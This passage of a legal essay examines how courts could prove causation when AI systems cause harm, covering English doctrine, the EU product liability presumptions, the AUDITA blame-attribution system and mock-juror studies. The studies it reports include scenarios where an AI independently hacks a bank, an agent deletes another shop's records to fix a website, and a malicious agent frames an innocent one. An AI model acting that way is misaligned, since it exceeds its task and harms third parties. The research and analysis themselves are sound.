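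The statement first suggests experiments. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, quotes its view that expert evidence, particularly "expert evidence obtained through experimentation", can sometimes fill gaps in the facts. Mills & Reeve describe experts reviewing the prompts and generating different scenarios to find out how the system reached its output. This will settle many cases. If the chatbot recommends a blowtorch in 600 of 1,000 runs without the safeguard and in 2 of 1,000 with it, nobody needs to argue about whether the difference is noise. In the homeowner's case, experiments can supply the probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 but can't determine whether 33% or 80% is the right figure.

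Sometimes the experiment is impossible because the records are missing. If the defendant's own breach caused the gap, English judges may treat the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The leading case is *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a deafness claim against a ferry company that had failed to measure the noise on its ships. Mandagere reports that the taskforce would apply this approach to AI where a developer failed to record inputs that it should have recorded, or where a professional failed to write down why they relied on an output.

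The approach in *Keefe* resembles the one in *Haft*, where the court moved the burden of proof to the motel, but it helps the claimant less. Under *Keefe*, the claimant still has the burden, but the court is more generous in deciding whether they have met it. *Keefe* also helps only if the developer had a duty to keep the record. A developer that deleted its customers' conversations to protect their privacy may have done nothing wrong.

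If the developer had kept the prompt but discarded the hidden instructions, a generous court could accept the homeowner's reconstruction of those instructions. It is harder to say what generosity would mean when the missing evidence concerns monotonicity, because even the most careful developer could not have recorded whether it holds.

### Fairchild and material contribution

The taskforce points to *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* for gaps that no record could fill. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Scientists couldn't tell which exposure had caused the disease, so no worker could prove a case against any one employer on the ordinary test. In 2002 the House of Lords held that a worker needed to prove only that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

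According to Mandagere, the statement suggests that a court might similarly depart from the usual approach when AI's "black box" nature makes it scientifically impossible to show the correct counterfactual. The homeowner's case is a good candidate for this because the counterfactual really is impossible to show and the experiment proves that the breach raised the risk.

An exception for any breach that raises risk would leave very little of the but-for test in AI cases, because nearly every missing safeguard raises some risk. A developer whose breach raised the risk from 0.29 to 0.30 could have to pay for the whole house. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), English judges held that an employer liable under *Fairchild* should pay only in proportion to the risk it had added, although Parliament soon reversed this for mesothelioma. On that approach, the homeowner would recover 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or a third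 of the loss. That fraction is also the fixed-noise probability, so a court could reach a sensible sum without deciding whether the safeguard would have saved the house.

The taskforce treats material contribution to damage as a separate doctrine. Mishcon de Reya explain that it applies when several parties, each in breach of duty, contribute to a single harm, and no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. Courts have mostly used it for industrial disease and clinical negligence, but the UK Supreme Court recently endorsed it more generally. The taskforce sees no reason in principle not to use it for AI.

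Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), lawyers at Shoosmiths, report the statement's example. Two waste plants, one staffed only by people and the other using an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river. Together they take the pollution over a threshold.

On those facts, the special doctrine may not be needed. Suppose the threshold is 70 units and each plant discharges 40. If we hold the other plant's discharge fixed, the level without the AI plant's discharge would have been 40, so the AI plant's breach is an ordinary but-for cause. The same goes for the other plant. But if a third plant also discharges 40, the total is 120, and taking away any one discharge leaves 80, still above the threshold. No plant is then a but-for cause, and none could have done the damage alone. Material contribution makes a difference in this case, and the NESS test would also count all three as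 causes.

It wouldn't help the homeowner, because Mandagere says that the doctrine requires more than one wrongdoer, and only the developer did anything wrong.

### The European presumptions

The European Union has dealt with the burden of proof directly, in its new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems. (In Britain, Mills & Reeve report, the taskforce thinks that the strict product liability regime probably doesn't cover pure software or AI supplied as a service.)

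Article 10 starts from the usual position that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. It then tells courts to presume some of these, though the defendant can always rebut the presumption:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The defect | The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose |
| The defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
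| The defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage |
| The causal link | The product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect |
| The defect, the causal link or both | Despite disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the point is likely |

So if a developer withholds its logs, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective, but not automatically that the defect caused the fire. To get that second presumption, the homeowner would use the fourth row and argue that a house fire is typical of what happens when a chatbot gives dangerous household advice. If the court agreed, the developer would have to show that the safeguard would probably not have prevented the fire. Its best evidence is the 67% chance that the blowtorch answer would have come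 up anyway. That figure depends on the untestable assumption, but a court that found the assumption plausible might still accept the figure.

The last row is harder to use. If "likely" means more than 50%, the presumption barely helps the homeowner, because showing that would already prove the link in most courts. The presumption makes more sense if courts accept a lower figure, but the directive doesn't specify one.

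Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. They cover products placed on the market after that date, while older products stay under the 1985 directive that this one replaces. The new rules cover lost data only if the owner didn't use it for professional purposes, so they wouldn't help the accountant whose AI agent deleted client records.

The AI Liability Directive would have suited the homeowner even better. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, and later withdrew it. Article 4 would have let courts presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. To rely on this presumption, the claimant would have had to establish the fault, show that the output or failure led to the damage, and persuade the court that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output or failure.

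The homeowner's only difficulty is proving the link between the missing safeguard and the answer, which the court would have presumed. But the presumption would have covered only the link to the output. The parents in *Raine* would still have had to prove that what ChatGPT wrote led to their son's death, and the patient's family in the scan case would still have had to prove that the missing flag led to the late treatment.

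### Could software find the cause?

Gerhard Wagner, a German law professor, is optimistic that computers will eventually make causation easier to prove. In *Causal AI* (2024), he distinguishes forward-looking causation (how likely a type of act is to cause harm) from backward-looking causation (whether an act caused harm in the case at hand). Courts applying the but-for test must decide the second. Wagner expects advances in computer science to help mainly with the first, by extracting causal relationships from the huge datasets companies already hold. The dangers of cigarettes and asbestos took decades to establish, and causal AI might have revealed them much earlier.

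The chatbot case shows that this wouldn't settle causation in court. The expert's 2,000 runs already answer the forward-looking question almost perfectly, since only the safeguard differed between the two groups. The parties know how much the safeguard reduces the risk, but they still can't agree on whether it would have saved this house.

Wagner's tools would be more useful for predicting how people behave, such as how users respond to a blunt warning. Researchers could compare thousands of users who received one with thousands who didn't. But the chatbot may give blunt warnings mostly to people who already seem reckless, which would make the warnings look harmful. Wagner recognises this problem. A causal model can account for the variables it contains, but a hidden variable may still explain the result.

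Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and had a computer learn a treatment policy from records that left out blood glucose and diabetes. By standard measures the policy looked better than the existing treatment, but it was worse. Their counterfactual method overestimated the policy just as much overall, but it also produced an imagined course of treatment for each patient, which a doctor could compare with the full chart. In one case, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge. An expert's counterfactual in court should be open to the same kind of inspection.

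Du and Chen's system, AUDITA, investigates what caused an accident involving a team of AI agents and robots. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and the system seals the record so that later tampering can be detected. After an accident, AUDITA discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It tests the remaining commands with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, then re-runs the events to check the result. It scores each agent's causal involvement from 0 to 1. If two agents' commands were each enough to cause the harm, each agent scores one half. AUDITA separately checks whether each agent broke a duty registered in advance.

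Du and Chen first tried this on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, with faults deliberately added. They measured each method's error, meaning how far its scores were from the correct ones. The version of AUDITA meant for real use had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best rival method and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. Without the check on duties, AUDITA's error rose to 0.408.

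The "correct" scores came from the same kind of definition that AUDITA applies, including the duties. The results therefore show that AUDITA applies the definition accurately, which is useful, but they can't show that a court should adopt it.

In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, AUDITA assigned no blame, whereas the language models identified a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. A court should therefore be wary of expert evidence that relies only on a chatbot's reading of the logs.

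Du and Chen also had a malicious agent frame an innocent one. The attacker did something harmful only if the victim had sent a particular message, so the harm would not have happened but for that message. This worked in all 600 trials, and anyone who treated a but-for cause as a culprit would have blamed the wrong agent. AUDITA gave the victim the highest possible score for causal involvement but never found it culpable, because the victim had broken no duty.

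The evidence has limits that matter for litigation. Du and Chen simulated their accidents, though they modelled them on 42 public records of robot accidents. On ordinary logs that nobody could re-run, a reduced version of AUDITA identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, while language models reading the same logs did so 41% to 51% of the time. The language models in the tests also always chose the most likely token, so there was no noise to hold fixed or draw again, and the homeowner's problem did not arise.

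AUDITA's verdicts also depend heavily on the duties that people register. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding on who was culpable changed in about 70% of incidents.

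## How lay people and mock jurors assign causation to AI systems

Jurors, unlike AUDITA, have their own standards of conduct, which may affect what they treat as a cause and what as background. This matters in American cases such as *Benavides v. Tesla*, where a jury decides what caused the harm.

Knobe and Shapiro (2021), in *Proximate Cause Explained*, argue that judges' rulings on proximate cause follow ordinary people's causal judgments, and that both depend on how abnormal each person's conduct was. Their first example is *Henningsen v. Markowitz*, a New York case in which a shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a 13-year-old in 1924. The boy's mother tried to return it, but the shopkeeper refused to take it back, so she hid it. Six months later the boy found it. He and a friend were shooting at a target when a shot blinded a younger child in one eye. The court held the shopkeeper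 liable despite the intervening events. Knobe and Shapiro argue that hiding a rifle badly is no more abnormal than selling one to a child, so the mother's carelessness didn't stop the sale from being a proximate cause of the injury.

Knobe and Shapiro propose that people first judge whether someone broke a norm. On their account, that judgment affects whom people see as a cause, which then affects whom they hold liable. Many legal scholars think instead that judges first decide who ought to pay and then call that person the proximate cause.

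### How norms change causal judgments

Breaking a rule can make the rule-breaker seem like more of a cause, as in the experiment with the receptionist's pens, and other people seem like less of one. In another experiment described by Knobe and Shapiro, a woman buys the left half of a pair of bookends. Participants saw her as less of a cause of the couple's owning the pair if her husband had stolen the right half than if he had bought it. Participants' wish to excuse her can't easily explain this, because owning bookends harms nobody.

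The pattern changes when either person's act would have been enough to cause the outcome. In one scenario, a boss tells Suzy to be in the office at 9 a.m. and tells Billy to stay away. Both arrive at 9 and set off a motion detector that either of them would have triggered alone. Participants rated Billy as less of a cause when he had broken the rule than when he was allowed to be there.

A formula by Thomas Icard and colleagues predicts both results:

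$$\text{causal strength} = (1 - p) \times \text{necessity} + p \times \text{sufficiency}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that people imagine the factor happening, which is higher for normal factors. Necessity is whether the outcome depended on the factor. Sufficiency is how far the factor would still have been enough for the outcome if other things had been a little different. When the outcome needs two factors, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is the normality of the other factor. When either factor is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is $p$.

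In the scan case, the harm needed both failures in the either-check hospital, while either failure was enough in the both-checks hospital. If we measure normality by the earlier invented frequencies (2% for the tool's misses and 30% for unopened scans), the formula gives:

| | Developer's failure | Radiologist's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Either-check hospital | 0.98 + (0.02 × 0.30) = 0.986 | 0.70 + (0.30 × 0.02) = 0.706 |
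| Both-checks hospital | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The rarer failure looks like the bigger cause in the first hospital and the smaller one in the second, where the formal normality ordering gave a tie. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes a growing body of evidence for this reversal. The reversal might not show up in a jury's verdict, though, because jurors who divide fault between a developer and a radiologist have to judge both causes. Knobe and Shapiro mention a study by Justin Sytsma in which the effect appeared only when participants did not have to judge both.

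### Rulings that fit, and some that don't

Knobe and Shapiro tested their theory on cases from a leading treatise that takes the rival view, which reduces the risk that they picked cases to favor their theory. Many of the rulings fit the theory. For example, if a careless driver injures someone and a doctor then makes an ordinary mistake in treating the injury, the driver is still a proximate cause of the further harm, but if a nurse attacks the patient out of spite, the driver isn't a proximate cause of the attack.

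Foreseeability, the treatise's explanation for such rulings, doesn't always work. In one case, an oil tank that the defendant had failed to clean out exploded when lightning struck it. In another, someone deliberately pushed the plaintiff into a hole that the defendant had carelessly dug in a pavement. Neither the lightning nor the push was foreseeable, yet only the first defendant was liable. Moral abnormality distinguishes the cases, because the push was much worse than the digging, whereas lightning isn't a moral wrong.

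This pattern would help AI developers when a user commits a crime, since the crime is usually worse than the developer's carelessness. But courts make an exception when the defendant's duty was to guard against that act. A hotel that left its safe unlocked was still liable after a burglar took a guest's jewellery. Knobe and Shapiro accept that their model gets such cases wrong and suggest adding an exception for protective duties, which no experiment had yet tested. Madison Askins would need that exception in her suit over the Florida State University shooting. She would presumably say that safeguards against helping gunmen exist because of people like Phoenix Ikner.

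Courts also tend to hold that a sane person's suicide displaces someone else's earlier negligence as the cause of death, though not an intentional wrong such as blackmail. Knobe and Shapiro attribute this partly to the moral stigma that suicide still carries. If they are right, that stigma could influence jurors in a case like *Raine*, even though it has no bearing on whether a safer chatbot would have prevented the death.

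The theory has weaker support from cases where each of two causes was enough to produce the harm. When two speeding motorcyclists frightened a horse at the same moment, a court held both liable, as the theory predicts for equally abnormal acts. In *Cook*, the defendant's negligent fire merged with a fire of unknown origin, and the court did not hold the defendant liable, though most American courts would. Knobe and Shapiro can explain either result, so these cases give their theory little support. On their account, the innocent fire looks like more of a cause than the negligent one, but it doesn't make the negligent one look like less of a cause than it otherwise would. Judges may disagree about whether the first effect is enough to excuse the defendant.

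### An AI system that hacks a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado ask similar questions about AI. In five online studies, British and American participants read about the theft of millions of dollars from a bank's accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses, and how likely the losses would have been without that party. A low likelihood rating means that participants saw the party as a strong but-for cause. Participants also rated blame and foreseeability, and these ratings mostly followed the causal ratings.

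The first study gave 50 participants a scenario in which a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly" and the system decides by itself to hack the accounts. Participants rated the AI higher as a cause of the losses (80.4) than the user (42.2). Consistent with those ratings, they judged the losses less likely without the AI (16.1) than without the user (38.3).

The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

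| What happens | User as cause | AI as cause | Likelihood without the user | Likelihood without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 24 | 22 |
| The user asks only for money | 51 | 80 | 41 | 19 |
| The AI chooses the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 48 | 29 |

In the first row, participants thought the losses were about equally unlikely without the user and without the AI, so by their own estimates both were but-for causes to a similar degree. Yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. Something other than the but-for test must have affected these ratings, probably the user's criminal intention or the AI's lack of independence.

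A court would need to know which question a juror had answered. Suppose the bank sues the developer, and a juror who is asked whether the AI "caused" the losses thinks mainly of the criminal who gave the instruction. The developer might then win on factual causation, even if the same juror would agree that the theft could not have happened without its product. The ratings don't quite support that outcome, since 62 is still above the middle of the scale.

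The study's counterfactual question also differs from tort law's because it removes the AI or the user altogether. A court would normally keep the AI and correct the breach, for instance by imagining that the AI refused to hack anything. Participants had to decide for themselves what would replace the missing AI or user. In the second row, they put the likelihood of the losses without the user at 41, even though his request triggered the hacking in the story. Millions of people use this AI in the story, so some participants may have imagined someone else making a similar request.

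The third study, with 160 participants, swapped the roles, with the AI giving the instruction and a man doing the hacking. When the AI told him to hack the bank, participants gave him a causal rating of 84 and the AI 56. When it told him only to make money, the ratings were 93 and 27. In the second study, a human who gave the same vague instruction had received 51. But participants' estimates of how likely the losses were without the instruction were similar whether a human (41) or the AI (46) gave it. Whether the party was human therefore affected the causal ratings much more than the but-for estimates.

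Carro and Lagnado think people may see AI systems as less autonomous than humans, which is plausible, but they did not measure perceived control directly. Earlier findings are mixed on whether people blame machines more than humans. In some studies of self-driving vehicles, people blamed the automated driver more than a human one, but in another they blamed it less when both had made mistakes.

### Adding the developer

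The fourth study, with about 160 participants, added the company that built the AI. In one version, a malicious user orders the hacking, and the developer has released the system after its own tests showed that it could suggest attacks on banks. In the other, the user asks only for money, and the developer has failed to do adequate security tests.

| Party | Cause (malicious user) | Likelihood without that party | Cause (user asks for money) | Likelihood without that party |
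|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 86 | 59 | 38 | 57 |
| AI system | 54 | 24 | 73 | 19 |
| Developer | 78 | 29 | 82 | 28 |

The malicious user has the highest causal rating in his version of the story, yet participants, on average, thought the losses would probably have happened without him. On those estimates, the AI and the developer would be but-for causes of the losses, but he would not. In the second study, the estimated likelihood of the losses without the same malicious user was only 24. Perhaps knowing that a company had released a system capable of attacking banks made it easier to imagine another criminal using it. If so, evidence about one defendant changed the background assumptions participants used to judge someone else.

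Mentioning the developer also reduced the innocent user's causal rating, from 51 to 38, even though the new version added that he had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The AI's rating fell less, from 80 to 73. These results are some evidence against the worry that people will blame an autonomous system and forget the company behind it. They also suggest that jurors might take a missing safety test seriously as a cause, as the patient's family in the scan case would want.

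In the fifth study, also with 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts: a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the model at 69, the tool at 78 and the user at 25. The user had scored 51 when the AI was a single system. He had done nothing different, so a user's lawyer might be able to make a client look like less of a cause just by describing the technology in more detail. (That wouldn't have helped the malicious user, who scored 89.)

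All five studies used versions of the same bank story, and participants rated it without a judge's instructions or any discussion. The exact numbers would probably differ in a case about a missed tumour or a teenager's death.

### Fault that the AI system can't bear

Jurors often have to express their views on fault as percentages, as the *Benavides* jury did. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans with university degrees to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI. They first taught participants that conduct counts as fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and the harm was foreseeable.

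Each participant judged two of four stories about a $100,000 loss. In one, which resembles the accountant's case, a restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix a slow website, and the agent frees space on a shared server by deleting a neighbouring shop's records. In another, a fan makes several fake recordings of an influencer pretending to be a kidnap victim, one of them with AI. A stranger plays one of the recordings to cheat the influencer's husband, but nobody knows which one.

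Participants divided the fault three times. First, they could assign some to the AI system as well as to the victim, the user and the company that deployed it. They then learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the fault among the other three. Finally, they learned how percentages of fault are converted into damages and divided the fault again, with a calculator showing the result.

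In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one story. One put 65% on the agent that had deleted the records and no separate blame on the company, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". When participants had to move the AI's share elsewhere, the company often didn't receive all of it. One participant's answers about a leaked manuscript illustrate the two ways in which Nguyen and colleagues measured this:

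| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If every other share grew in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Compared with the second row, some of the AI's fault went to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 answers (73%), and compared with the third row, in 26 of 95 (27%). The first comparison would be right if the law treated an AI system like an employee, whose faults count as the employer's. Until a court or legislature decides that, the second is probably fairer, since American law commonly divides a bankrupt party's share in proportion. Those 26 answers were only about 7% of the answers analysed. The experiment also had no group that repeated the task with the AI still available, so some of the shift may have occurred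 simply because participants reconsidered their answers.

A small change in how fault is divided can cost a victim a lot of money. In some states, a victim who is 50% at fault recovers nothing, while one who is 49% at fault recovers $51,000 of a $100,000 loss. Other rules let a victim collect the whole award from one defendant whose fault passes a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues expected participants who learned about such a rule to adjust their percentages in the victim's favour.

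Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold in either direction after participants learned a rule with a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned rules without one. Across all four rules combined, answers shifted by 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a clear effect, but the estimates were imprecise. For the rule with a 51% threshold, the interval ran from −1.3 to 14.9 points, so a fairly large effect is still possible. Best and Donohue's earlier study of real verdicts found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where this would bar compensation, although those states may differ in other ways.

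The participants who did cross a threshold never mentioned the money when they explained why. One reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated the same reasons as before. Another had assigned the company no fault for a harmful weight-loss plan, then learned that a victim could collect full damages from a defendant with any fault. This participant then imagined a better-trained AI that asked about existing illnesses, and raised the company's fault to 10%. The story had not changed, but the participant was now comparing the AI's output with a different alternative, which a judge who saw only the percentages could not know.

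### Whether to let jurors use their sense of what is normal

These experiments show how people choose among the many conditions that a harm depended on, but not whether they choose well. They also leave out the hardest part of many trials, because participants are given facts that the two sides in court would call experts to dispute. In the fourth bank study, participants read that, according to experts, proper security tests could have anticipated the failure. In the kidnapping story, Nguyen and colleagues told participants that the scam would have failed without the fan's recordings.

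Knobe and Shapiro give the best argument for letting normality guide jurors. Nobody can take precautions against everything, so it is fair to expect people to plan for the normal possibilities. A driver should leave enough room in case the car in front brakes suddenly, but needn't bulletproof the car in case someone opens fire. On this view, jurors who give less weight to a developer's mistake because a user did something outrageous are responding to what the developer could reasonably have been expected to prepare for. Jurors also have to narrow down the causes, and their shared sense of what is normal may be more predictable than a judge's theory of causation.

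Jiménez, in *Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence*, objects that the general population's understandings are not the ones that matter in law, because legal concepts belong to an artificial and highly technical system of government. The fifth bank study gives this objection some support, since it is hard to think of a legal reason why describing the AI as two parts should make a user less of a cause.

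Knobe and Shapiro's argument is about proximate cause and is much weaker for factual cause. Whether a user behaved outrageously may affect what a developer should have prepared for, but it doesn't determine whether a safeguard would have worked. The current *Restatement* recommends that jury instructions keep factual cause separate from the limits on liability, and calls "proximate cause" a poor term for those limits. In the bank case, a judge could first ask jurors whether the theft would probably have happened if the developer had done the missing tests and acted on the results. They would need to answer no before considering whether the user's crime should relieve the developer of liability.

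The bank studies suggest that jurors might be able to do this, since participants gave different answers when Carro and Lagnado asked separately about causation and about what would have happened otherwise. But neither experiment tested whether such instructions would stop blame from influencing their answers about causation. Nguyen and colleagues did teach the but-for test, and let people retry the comprehension questions as often as they liked. They also encouraged anyone who struggled to leave, which a court can't do when selecting jurors, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up.
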